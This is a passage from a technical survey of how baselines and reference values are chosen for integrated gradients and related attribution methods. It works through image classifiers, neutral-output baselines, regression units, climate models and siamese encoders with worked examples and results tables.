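2. Run the input and the reference through the network and record the activations of the second-to-last layer.
3. Compute the gradient, with respect to the input's pixels, of the distance between the two sets of activations.
4. Scale this gradient to a fixed size and take a small step against it, so that the network's internal representation of the image moves towards that of the reference.
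5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the new image, keeping every image along the way. The last one is the baseline, and the whole series is the path.
6. For each step, multiply the slope of the explained class's output by the change in each pixel, and add up the products over all steps.

The reference photograph only determines the direction in which the input changes and is not used as the baseline, so the dog in the picture stays where it is instead of blending into an unrelated scene.

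Zhuo and Ge illustrate the method with $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input (3, 3). The straight line from (0, 0) gives $x_2$ zero attribution, because $x_2 - 1$ is always the smaller term. Their path ends at (0, 1) and gives both features some attribution. But from (2, 3) onwards it runs along the kink where the two terms are equal, and the completeness proof excludes such paths.

For ImageNet photographs and an Inception-v3 network, they report these results, where the baselines for expected gradients came from the same distribution as the references for *IG2*:

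| Method | Agreement with marked objects | Adding top pixels | Deleting top pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Expected gradients | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| *IG2* | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

The first column shows how well the attributions separate the object from the rest of the picture, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *IG2* scores clearly higher than the other methods on this measure, but it nearly ties with expected gradients on deletion.

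The results for maps of defects on silicon wafers help separate the effect of the baseline from that of the path. With a straight path, agreement with the marked defects was 0.732 from a black baseline and 0.845 from the constructed one. Adding the new path raised it only to 0.849, while expected gradients with other wafers as baselines reached 0.850. Zhuo and Ge used normal wafers as references for the defective ones, so the contrast was already obvious, and simple averaging did about as well on this measure. *IG2* did better on the other three measures.

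The constructed baseline still requires choosing a contrast. References from classes that the network scored as plausible gave better agreement than references from unrelated classes on photographs with a distracting second object (0.905 against 0.864), but worse agreement on photographs with a plain background (0.755 against 0.781). Zhuo and Ge therefore average over references from many classes by default.

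They also claim that their baseline stays close to real data, unlike an adversarial one. The procedure does not guarantee this, since it matches only the activations of one layer and has no term that keeps the image realistic. It uses the same kind of gradient descent as an adversarial attack, but attacks usually limit how far the image may change.

### Weighting and selecting baselines

Other proposals keep a set of baselines but don't treat them all alike. One is Shapley Integrated Gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as building its set by proportional sampling to better approximate the groups of features that Shapley values compare.

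Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, give each baseline a weight that depends on the input. They start with six baselines: a black image, a white one, one in the photograph's median colour, one in the average colour of its corners, and two of random noise. For each baseline, they compute integrated gradients, rank the pixels, and count how many of the top pixels they have to mask to halve the network's score. Baselines that need fewer masked pixels get larger weights. If three baselines needed 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pixels, their weights would be 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

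They compared this with equal weights for the same six images, which they call expected gradients although none of the baselines is a training photograph. The results are averages over seven image networks:

| | Equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Score while deleting top pixels (lower is better) | 0.0575 | 0.0428 |
| Overlap with the marked object | 0.407 | 0.455 |
| Seconds per image | 0.60 | 3.45 |

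The improvement on deletion is partly due to how the weights are chosen. They favour baselines whose top pixels lower the score quickly when masked, which is almost what the deletion test measures. The overlap with marked objects doesn't have this problem, and it improved on all seven networks, by 6% to 19%. But it measures whether the attributions lie on the object, and a network may also rely on the background.

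Masking a pixel also requires replacing it with something, and the procedure takes a "neutral" value as given. So a method for choosing among baselines still requires someone to decide which value represents an absent pixel.

Completeness holds in a weaker form. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the weighted average of the outputs at the baselines, but the weights change from one input to the next. This may not matter for a heatmap, but it would for insurance premiums, because each customer's attributions would explain the difference from a different reference premium. Weights that depend on the input also don't fit the contrastive view well. A refused applicant who asks for a comparison with accepted applicants would get a comparison with whichever of them produced the most effective ranking of features.

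## Neutral output instead of zero output

To give every input the same reference output, a practitioner can first choose a neutral prediction, which is what the model should predict without any information about the case, and then look for baselines that produce it. For a classifier with 1,000 equally likely classes, the neutral prediction is 0.001 per class, so a neutral baseline also gives a near-zero output. For most other models, the neutral prediction is not close to zero.

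### Three meanings of neutral

With no information about the classes, a neutral output might give each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. If the class frequencies are known, the neutral output can match them instead. A third option is the constant prediction with the lowest training loss, which is what a model would learn without any inputs. For regression with squared error, that constant is the mean outcome.

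Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. Equal probabilities give a neutral risk of 0.5, and class frequencies give 0.01. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, averages to

$$-0.01 \log c - 0.99 \log(1 - c)$$

for a constant prediction $c$. This is lowest at $c = 0.01$, so the third definition agrees with the second here. It doesn't always. With absolute error the best constant is 0, because most patients are healthy, and with a cross-entropy loss that counts every sick patient 99 times it is 0.5.

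The choice determines what the attributions add up to. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.30, the totals are:

| Reference | Risk at the reference | Total in probability | Total in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.85 |
| Class frequencies | 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.75 |
| Near zero | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 8.36 |

Relative to equal probabilities, this patient's features lowered the risk, even though the patient is 30 times as likely to be ill as the average patient. A doctor would probably find the class frequencies a more useful reference. In probability, the class frequencies give almost the same total as a near-zero reference. In log-odds, the two totals are far apart, and the near-zero total depends on the exact value chosen. Moving the reference from 0.0001 to 0.000001 raises the total from 8.36 to 12.97.

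### Many inputs are neutral

A neutral output doesn't determine a baseline any more than a near-zero one does. Take a classifier with the logit $2x_1 - x_2$, where both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a probability of 0.5 be neutral. Every input with $x_2 = 2x_1$ has this output. For the input (1, 0), whose logit is 2, four of these baselines give:

| Neutral baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
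|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0.33, 0.67) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Fixing one output number typically removes one dimension from the space of possible inputs, and fixing the probabilities of $K$ classes removes $K - 1$. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and images of 150,528 numbers each, the set of neutral images would have 149,529 dimensions. Any method that aims for a neutral output therefore needs a second rule for choosing among neutral inputs, and the proposals differ mainly in this rule.

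### Equal percentiles

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* lets the model's user choose the neutral value, which is the output at which their decision changes. For example, a clinic that sends patients for a scan at a 5% risk would use 0.05 rather than the class frequency or an equal probability.

For a network with a single layer, the method chooses among neutral inputs by percentile. A feature that raises the output is set to its $p$-th percentile in the data, and a feature that lowers it is set to its $(100 - p)$-th. The search starts at $p = 0$, where the output is lowest, and raises $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to the neutral value. In the example above, it stops at the 33rd percentile of $x_1$ and the 67th of $x_2$ (the third row of the table). The paper calls such baselines fair because every feature is equally far along its own range, measured from the end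 that gives the lowest output. It also proves that a fair baseline exists for any output the network can produce, provided the activation functions are continuous and never reverse direction, and the features vary continuously, which yes/no features do not.

Deeper networks are harder, because a feature may raise one hidden unit and lower another. The method therefore makes a separate copy of each unit for every route from it to the output, treats each copy as a small single-layer network, and searches backwards from the output. Each copy in the first hidden layer gets its own baseline, so a network with two hidden layers of ten units has 100 baselines, and one with three has 1,000. The method then compares the input with many baselines at once, which together need not correspond to any single input that someone could inspect.

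The paper tests this with Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features, and on records of whether credit card clients defaulted. It uses a neutral value of 0.5. When features were removed in order of importance, only the neutral baseline made the average size of the logit fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data. The method guarantees the end point, because removing every feature leaves the baseline, where the network's output of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of zero.

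A second test retrained the network without the most important features to see how much accuracy it lost. Averaging over the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. The paper concludes that the two rank features about equally well. The credit sample contained equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters. The threshold, the class frequencies and equal probabilities were therefore all 0.5, so the test can't show which of them matters.

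### The most uncertain input

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that people usually choose baselines that look uninformative to a person, or that are average for the dataset, when the question is what is uninformative to the model. Tan measures this by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

which is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. The baseline is the input with the highest entropy. A program finds it by gradient ascent, changing the input step by step in the direction that makes the prediction more uncertain. This takes one search per model, because the same baseline serves every input. A simpler version gives all pixels the same value and searches only over that value.

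Tan first built small datasets in which only some features determined the class, so the correct explanation was known. Integrated gradients came closest to that explanation when the baseline was near the entropy maximum. No correct explanation is known for handwritten digits, so Tan combined the results of 17 attribution methods and looked for the baseline whose attributions best matched the combined result. That baseline was again close to the entropy maximum for two of the networks and shifted towards it for two others. This is weaker evidence because it measures agreement between methods rather than correctness, and integrated gradients was one of the 17.

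Tan also compared baselines by replacing the pixels with positive attributions and measuring how uncertain the network became. These are the average scores on 10,000 digits, where higher is better:

| Baseline | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Random attributions, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 |
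| Maximum entropy, pixels free to differ | 0.321 | 0.511 |

The full version clearly performed best on one network but performed worse than a baseline of zeros on the other. The test also favours the method, because it replaces pixels with those from the maximum-entropy baseline and measures success by entropy.

The objective doesn't require the result to look like real data. If several inputs reach the maximum, the starting point of the search determines which one the program finds.

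### A path through predictions

*FRInGe* also treats equal class probabilities as neutral, but it builds a separate path for each input. Its name stands for Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, after a way of measuring distances between probability distributions. Taking the square root of every probability turns a prediction into a point on a sphere, because the squares of these roots sum to one. The shortest route between two predictions $p$ and $q$ is then an arc with the angle

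$$\theta = \arccos \sum_{c=1}^{K} \sqrt{p_c\, q_c}$$

Changes in probability count for more near certainty on this scale. With two classes, the halfway point between probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5 is 0.84, whereas the ordinary average is 0.75.

The method works backwards from the input:

1. Compute the model's prediction for the input and mark evenly spaced points on the arc from there to equal probabilities.
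2. Find a small change to the image that moves the prediction towards the next point. The calculation takes into account how strongly each possible change affects the whole prediction, and it favours smooth changes over speckled ones.
3. Limit the step so that neither the prediction nor the image changes too much at once.
4. Repeat until the steps run out, and add up the gradients of the explained logit along the way, multiplied by the change in each pixel.
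5. Reverse the sign, so that the attributions describe the change from the last image to the input.

The last image is the baseline, but its prediction may not be neutral, because the limits on step size can prevent it from reaching neutrality. The attributions add up to the difference between the input's logit and this baseline's logit. *FRInGe* therefore reports the remaining distance from neutrality separately from the numerical error in the sum.

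A variant that needs less computation merges all classes except the explained one and aims for a probability of $1/K$ for that class. The paper compares both versions with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, and the table shows results for two of those networks. Insertion and deletion measure how the network's score changes as the program restores or blurs pixels in order of importance. The first measure also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match these changes.

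| Measure | Network | Full version | Cheaper variant | Integrated gradients | Blur Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, with sizes | ResNet-18 | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.443 | 0.577 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.673 | 0.735 |
| Insertion | ResNet-18 | 0.492 | 0.541 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.130 | 0.095 | 0.178 | 0.096 |
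| | Inception-v3 | 0.240 | 0.208 | 0.271 | 0.174 |

The full version beat all ten other methods on the first measure for five of the six networks. Blur Integrated Gradients was the best of the ten on ordinary insertion and deletion, perhaps because the tests also blurred the image.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the neutral reference, because the method also changes the path and smooths the images. Without the smoothing, *FRInGe* scored worse on the first measure and on insertion for all six networks, even though its target was still neutral.

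### The nearest undecided input

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend a boundary baseline, which is the closest point to the input where a two-class network outputs 0.5. The baseline must also lie within the data distribution. They argue that a line from a more distant boundary point may cross the boundary again before reaching the input, which mixes gradients from different parts of the boundary.

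Their search for boundary points can start at any example. The program picks a random training example from the class to which the network currently assigns the lower probability, and moves the current point towards it by a fraction that depends on how far the prediction is from 0.5. It repeats this, with smaller steps over time if necessary, until the prediction is 0.5. The user runs many such searches and takes the boundary point closest to the input.

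The evidence comes from four synthetic two-class datasets: two with two features, one with three, and one of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. On the two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, an exact method for small networks. This supports the search, but gives little evidence about whether the closest boundary point produces better explanations than other baselines.

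Morasso and colleagues count it as an advantage that their baseline gave only positive attributions, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. In a linear model, their baseline gives no negative attributions for any input, because moving from the nearest boundary point to the input changes each feature in the direction that favours the predicted class. With the logit $2x_1 - x_2$ and the input (1, 0.7), the nearest boundary point is (0.48, 0.96) and the attributions are 1.04 and 0.26. The second feature is above its average of 0.5, so it lowers the logit compared with a typical input, but its attribution is positive. Attributions from this baseline therefore would not show which features count against a diagnosis.

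### Averaging over real neutral inputs

The baselines so far are constructed inputs. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, an unreviewed working paper, proposes averaging over real ones instead. The neutral prediction $f_0$ is the constant with the lowest loss, which means the mean outcome in regression and the class frequencies in classification. The attributions are

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \text{ from baseline } X' \;\big|\; f(X') = f_0\big]$$

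where $X'$ is a random input from the data. This is expected gradients with the reference distribution restricted to inputs that the model already treats as neutral. Real data rarely contains inputs with exactly the right output, so a program approximates the average:

1. Compute the gap $r_j = f(x_j) - f_0$ for each training example $x_j$.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to $e^{-(r_j/\tau)^2/2}$. The bandwidth $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights fall, and Hentschel suggests the fifth percentile of the sizes of the gaps.
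3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$.
4. Compute integrated gradients from each example and take the weighted average.

For three examples with gaps of −1, 0 and 2 and a bandwidth of 1, the weights after the second step are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, which give an average gap of −0.19. The third step changes the weights to 0.26, 0.61 and 0.13, which makes the average gap zero. The third step can only work if some predictions lie above $f_0$ and others below it, or if some equal it.

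### A wrong total and a wrong split

Hentschel illustrates the method with the regression function $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal. The average of $(x_1 - 1)^2$ is 2 and the average of $x_2$ is 0, so the neutral prediction is 2. But the output at the mean input (0, 0) is 1. A mean-input baseline therefore explains $f(x) - 1$ instead of $f(x) - 2$, the difference from the neutral prediction.

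Since the function is a sum of one term per feature, each attribution is that feature's term at the input minus its average over the baselines. For the input (3, 1), where the output is 5, this gives:

| Reference | Average of $(x_1 - 1)^2$ | Average of $x_2$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
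| Canonical Integrated Gradients | 1.56 | 0.44 | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Neutral input (1.62, 1.62) | 0.38 | 1.62 | 3.62 | −0.62 | 3 |
| Neutral input (−0.62, −0.62) | 2.62 | −0.62 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 3 |

Hentschel distinguishes two errors here, neither of which more data corrects. Using the mean input as the baseline gives attributions with the wrong total, because the model's output for that input isn't neutral. Expected gradients gives the right total but divides it wrongly among the features, because its baselines are neutral only on average. Their average $x_2$ is 0, while real inputs near the neutral curve tend to have a higher $x_2$.

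The wrong total is the more serious error. A total of 4 is wrong for anyone who wants to explain the difference from 2, but the split is wrong only for someone who accepts Hentschel's reference distribution. The baselines in the last two rows of the table are both exactly neutral, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The neutral input (−0.41, 0), close to the centre of the data, gives the same split as expected gradients.

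Hentschel answers that a single point can be unrepresentative and that averaging over observed neutral inputs reflects the data. This is a reasonable second rule, but it follows from a preference for realistic baselines, not from neutrality.

In this example, the method's attributions vary less from baseline to baseline, so expected gradients would need almost four times as many baselines for equally precise averages.

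### Digits and houses

Hentschel also tested the method on 1,797 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a network that classified 98.1% of the test images correctly. The attributions are for centred logits. The table compares the method with other baselines. The correlation uses each pixel's average importance over 540 test images, and the last column uses the images one at a time.

| Baseline | Correlation of pixel importance | Images with the same top pixel |
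|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.754 | not reported |
| Mean image | 0.990 | 59% |
| Expected gradients | 0.989 | 55% |

Average importance mostly reflects where digits have strokes, and all the realistic baselines capture that. Explanations of individual images vary much more with the baseline. Even expected gradients gave a different most important pixel from the new method in almost half of the images, and the two methods shared about four of their top five pixels. The black baseline typically shared only two or three of its top five with the new method. These figures measure agreement and can't show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows the correct attributions.

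The choice of baseline mattered less for a network that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features. The neutral prediction was a log price of 12.014, or about $165,000. For the mean input, the network predicted 11.948, or about $154,500, so attributions from that baseline explain the difference from a house that is 6% cheaper than the neutral price. Average feature importance had a correlation of 0.996 with that from expected gradients, but the most important feature still differed for 17% to 20% of the houses.

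The new method took 1.5 seconds for 1,000 houses, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients, mainly because it used about 120 baselines instead of 1,000.

### Real inputs are rarely neutral

The method needs real inputs with neutral predictions, but a good classifier gives neutral predictions for few inputs. The digits network's average test loss was 0.062, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.062} = 0.94$ for the correct digit. For a neutral image, the network would give every digit a probability of about 0.1. Yet the weights were spread over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images, and most of these are very unlikely to have been close to neutral.

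Adjusting the weights hides this, because an average can be neutral when none of its members are. Two images with logits of 5 and −5 in a two-class problem average to zero, although the network is more than 99% sure about each. The reference is therefore neutral only on average, as it is in expected gradients. This would explain why the two methods had such similar precision on the digits, where expected gradients needed only about 8% more baselines.

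Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, directly measured how far the average output of equally weighted baselines was from neutral in a similar network. On a standardised scale, the average output of 100 images chosen for neutrality was 0.16 from the target, compared with 0.27 for 100 random images, 0.83 for the mean image and 2.13 for a black image. The images individually closest to the target missed it in similar directions, so their errors did not cancel when averaged, and the method had to shift its selection to compensate.

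The two papers also define the target differently. In the integrated gradients paper it is the logit of the average probability, and in the Shapley paper it is the average logit. Suppose 90% of patients have a predicted risk of 0.1% and the rest have 9.1%. The average risk is 1%, but the average logit corresponds to a risk of only 0.16%.

More classes make the problem much worse, because a neutral input has to match $K - 1$ logits at once. In Hentschel's analysis, the best bandwidth for $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(K+3)}$. Halving it takes 32 times as much data with two classes and 8,192 times as much with ten. With 1,000 classes, the factor has about 300 digits. Hentschel's practical rule avoids the need for so much data by widening the bandwidth to reach the available examples, but those examples are then further from neutral. Hentschel acknowledges in the Shapley paper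 that problems with very many classes may require simplifying the output.

A simpler method would match only the probability of the explained class, as the less compute-intensive variant of *FRInGe* does. This leaves a single condition regardless of the number of classes, but each class then has its own set of baselines. With shared baselines, a feature's attributions to all the centred logits sum to zero, so support for one class always counts against others. Separate baselines lose this property.

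### No evidence or conflicting evidence

Equal probabilities can mean that the network found no evidence, or that it found equally strong evidence for different classes. In the classifier with the logit $2x_1 - x_2$, the inputs (0, 0) and (0.5, 1) are both neutral. If zero means that a feature is absent, the first has neither feature, while the second has both and their effects cancel. For the input (1, 0), the baseline (0, 0) gives all the credit to $x_1$, the only feature present. The baseline (0.5, 1) gives half of it to $x_2$, because removing $x_2$ removes evidence against the class. Similarly, a photograph of a cat and a dog might get equal probabilities for the two animals. As a baseline for a photograph of a cat, it would give some of the credit to the absence of the dog.

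Entropy depends only on the output, so it can't distinguish these cases. Choosing a realistic baseline doesn't help much either, because realistic inputs near a decision boundary usually contain features of both classes. An empty input contains neither class's features, but its output may not be neutral. Of the digit baselines Hentschel compared, the black image contained the least evidence, and its output was by far the furthest from neutral.

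Whether conflicting evidence is a problem depends on the question. A loan applicant exactly at the threshold is a useful comparison for someone who was refused, even though that applicant's file has many strengths and weaknesses. The same baseline would mislead a reader who interprets each attribution as how much evidence that feature provides on its own.

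## Regression, similarity scores and object detection

Some regression models predict quantities whose zero depends on the unit, unlike a classifier's probabilities. A temperature of 0 is the freezing point of water in Celsius, but it corresponds to −17.8 °C in Fahrenheit and to absolute zero (−273.15 °C) in Kelvin. Searching for a baseline with a near-zero output will therefore lead to different baselines for the same model, depending on the unit of its output.

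### One model in three units

Suppose a model predicts a town's average temperature in degrees Celsius as $15 - 6.5h + 5s$, where $h$ is the height above sea level in kilometres and $s$ is the share of daylight hours with sunshine. For a town at 1 km with $s = 0.8$, it predicts 12.5 °C. To get a near-zero baseline, we can set the sunshine to 0 and raise the town until the prediction reaches zero. The table gives all attributions in Celsius degrees:

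| Unit of the output | Height at the baseline | Attribution to height | Attribution to sunshine | Sunshine's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 2.3 km | 8.5 | 4 | 32% |
| Fahrenheit | 5.0 km | 26.3 | 4 | 13% |
| Kelvin | 44.3 km | 281.7 | 4 | 1.4% |

Every row uses the same town and model, but sunshine goes from a major factor to a negligible one. The Kelvin baseline is also unrealistic because it puts the town in the stratosphere.

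The problem is how we chose the baseline. If the baseline is a sunless town at sea level, the attributions are −6.5 and 4 in both Celsius and Kelvin, because the 273.15 added to convert to Kelvin cancels in $f(x) - f(x')$. In Fahrenheit, both are 1.8 times as large, so their ratio stays the same. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same relative attributions whatever the output's unit, as long as the choice of baseline doesn't depend on that unit.

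Zero means the same thing in any unit when it stands for the absence of something, such as earthquakes, rainfall or money. For an anomaly, which is the difference from an average, zero means average conditions. But the average depends on the period, so a year with a temperature anomaly of zero relative to 1850–1880 is colder than a year with an anomaly of zero relative to 1991–2020. Even a meaningful zero may be a poor comparison, because few people want to know why a house costs $300,000 instead of $0.

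### Stating the reference value

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, make the comparison part of the user's question. The user states a reference value $\tilde{y}$, such as the usual price of an item, and the method explains

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

The attributions should add up to $g(x)$ in the unit of the prediction, so that they can be read as dollars or units of energy. Letzgus and colleagues therefore recommend methods that satisfy completeness, and models that predict the original quantity rather than a transformed version.

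To explain the difference between the output and $\tilde{y}$, integrated gradients needs a baseline where the output is $\tilde{y}$, and there are usually many such inputs. Subtracting $\tilde{y}$ from the output without changing the baseline doesn't change the attributions, because the constant cancels.

Their example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price, so $f = \max(P_1, P_2)$. The bids are 1,100 and 900. A seller might ask why the price is 1,100 and not 0, or why it is 1,100 and not 1,000, the least the seller would accept. The table works out both questions with integrated gradients and with Baseline Shapley, which changes the bids one at a time:

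| Reference price | Baseline bids | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1,100 and 0 | 650 and 450 |
| 1,000 | (1,000, 1,000) | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| 1,000 | (0, 1,000) | 183 and −83 | 150 and −50 |

Letzgus and colleagues say that with a reference of 0, both bidders get roughly half the credit. Baseline Shapley does split the credit this way, but integrated gradients gives all of it to the first bidder, who is ahead all along the straight-line path. With a reference of 1,000, they argue that only the first bidder should get credit, since the second would not have paid the minimum price. Both methods give this result in the middle row. In the last row, the baseline has the same output, but its second bidder offers 1,000, so the real second bidder, who offers less, gets a negative attribution.

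Rescaling the attributions from the first row doesn't work either. Multiplying 650 and 450 by 100/1,100 gives 59 and 41, which add up to the right total. But rescaling still gives the second bidder credit for raising the price above a level they never reached.

Letzgus and colleagues suggest choosing one suitable baseline, averaging over several, or clipping. Clipping replaces $g(x)$ with $\max(0, g(x))$, so every price below 1,000 counts as zero and the bids (0, 0) can stay as the baseline. They say this avoids the bias from choosing a new baseline, though clipping may add some bias of its own. With integrated gradients, clipping removes the part of the line where the price is below 1,000. If the output crosses the reference value only once, the result is the same as starting the path at the crossing, here at bids of 1,000 and 818, so clipping does choose a new baseline. It also works only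 if the reference value lies between the outputs at the old baseline and the input.

Most of their experiments use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and has no explicit baseline. They adapted it by rewriting the last layers so that the network computes $g(x)$, or by retraining the network to predict $g(x)$. On five small datasets, rewriting the layers gave attributions closer to Shapley values than rescaling did, with more than 22% lower error. The Shapley values were computed from the clipped function, so the comparison tests agreement with one way of accounting for the reference value.

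For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, a nearby reference age can give a narrower explanation. For a 96-year-old, all facial features contributed to the difference from age 10, but the difference from age 80 came mainly from the area around the eyes. For a baby in a hat, the hat became more important as the reference age rose. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken it for white hair.

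They also compared two references for the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. Zero has a physical meaning, since it describes atoms that are already separated, but explanations relative to zero assigned most of the energy to individual atoms, which made the bonds hard to tell apart. Double bonds and aromatic rings stood out, as a chemist would expect, when the reference was the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. This comparison isolates the effect of the reference less well than the one with faces, because it used two separately trained networks. When the researchers stretched one bond, the networks predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts, so the networks differed in more than their reference.

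### Four baselines for one temperature map

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) used whole temperature maps as baselines and took the reference value from the network's output. They had 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100, which differ in their natural fluctuations but share the effects of greenhouse gases, volcanoes and other outside influences. They trained a small network to predict a year's global mean temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations, from one simulation's map of 10,512 temperatures for that year. To do this well, the network has to ignore fluctuations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Its average error was 0.068 °C.

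For the 2022 map from one simulation, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction relative to four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Total to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
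| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The first map mostly shows that the tropics and subtropics are warm. Much of the deep tropics disappears from the maps made with the other baselines. The Himalayas matter in the comparison with 1850–1880 but not in the comparison with zero. In a nearly linear model, an attribution is a coefficient times the difference from the baseline. This probably explains both changes, because the tropics are far above 0 °C but have warmed relatively little, whereas the yearly average in high mountains can be close to 0 °C, so its difference from the zero baseline is small.

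The comparison with 2025 tests how the network responds to El Niño, which the zero map can't do. The simulated Pacific had a strong El Niño pattern in 2025, yet the region received almost no attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to treat El Niño as natural fluctuation. The high latitudes also received little attribution for the warming since 1850–1880, although they warmed a lot. The researchers suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming.

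For each baseline, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, an approximate Shapley method for neural networks, gave almost identical maps. Changing the baseline therefore affected the maps far more than changing the method, though Mamalakis and colleagues point out that their network is simple and the task close to linear. They warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, because the maps would answer different questions and that difference would look like a disagreement between the methods.

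They also argue that regression needs several baselines while classification needs only one, because a classifier's classes already define the alternatives. Merrick and Taly's loan applicant is a counterexample, since comparing the applicant with all applicants and comparing them with accepted applicants answered different questions about the same risk score.

### An average state that never occurs

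Mamalakis and colleagues recommend the average input as another informative baseline, because the attributions then show which departures from average conditions matter. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the system may never reach this average state, which can be a problem for a model trained on realistic states.

The study's test case is the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos with three variables:

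$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 10(Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = X(28 - Z) - Y, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - \tfrac{8}{3}Z$$

The state circles around one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. $X$ and $Y$ are mostly positive on one lobe and mostly negative on the other. The equations stay the same if $X$ and $Y$ both change sign, so each averages about zero in the long run. But if $X$ and $Y$ are both zero, their rates of change are zero too, so they stay at zero while $Z$ shrinks, and the state never moves onto a lobe. A trajectory that switches between the lobes therefore never passes through the average state.

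A baseline of zeros is no better. In the original coordinates, it is an equilibrium that the system never visits, and in standardised data it is the average state again, because every variable averages zero.

The study nevertheless used the average state as the baseline for explaining a network that forecasts the system a short time ahead. Because the system's true equations are known, the study could also compute the same path integral with their gradients instead of the network's. The sizes of the two sets of attributions had a correlation of at least 0.86, so the unrealistic baseline did little visible harm. But the system has only three variables, which makes it an easy case. Averaging thousands of weather maps gives a smooth map with no storms, which is much further from anything in the training data. The output for the average input may also differ from the average outcome, the problem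 that led Hentschel to average over real inputs.

Good forecasts don't guarantee good explanations either. On the lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate, its attributions agreed least with the equations. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong.

For weather and climate models, the study suggests baselines such as the average conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points). It recommends choosing a baseline that suits the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution.

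### Similarity scores

Some models compare two inputs. A siamese encoder, for example, uses the same network $e$ to turn each of two texts into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores their similarity by the product of the embeddings:

$$f(a, b) = \sum_k e_k(a)\, e_k(b)$$

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) attributes the similarity score between texts $a$ and $b$ to pairs of features, one from each text. It uses pairs because applying integrated gradients to $a$ with $b$ held fixed would show which words in $a$ raise the score, but not which words in $b$ they match.

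Each text needs its own baseline, $r_a$ or $r_b$. Along the straight line from $r_a$ to $a$, the method averages the slope of every embedding number $e_k$ with respect to every input feature $i$. The result is a table of average slopes, $J^a_{ki}$, which Möller and colleagues call an integrated Jacobian. They compute $J^b_{kj}$ for the other text in the same way. The attribution to the pair of features $i$ and $j$ is

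$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_{a,i}) \left( \sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj} \right) (b_j - r_{b,j})$$

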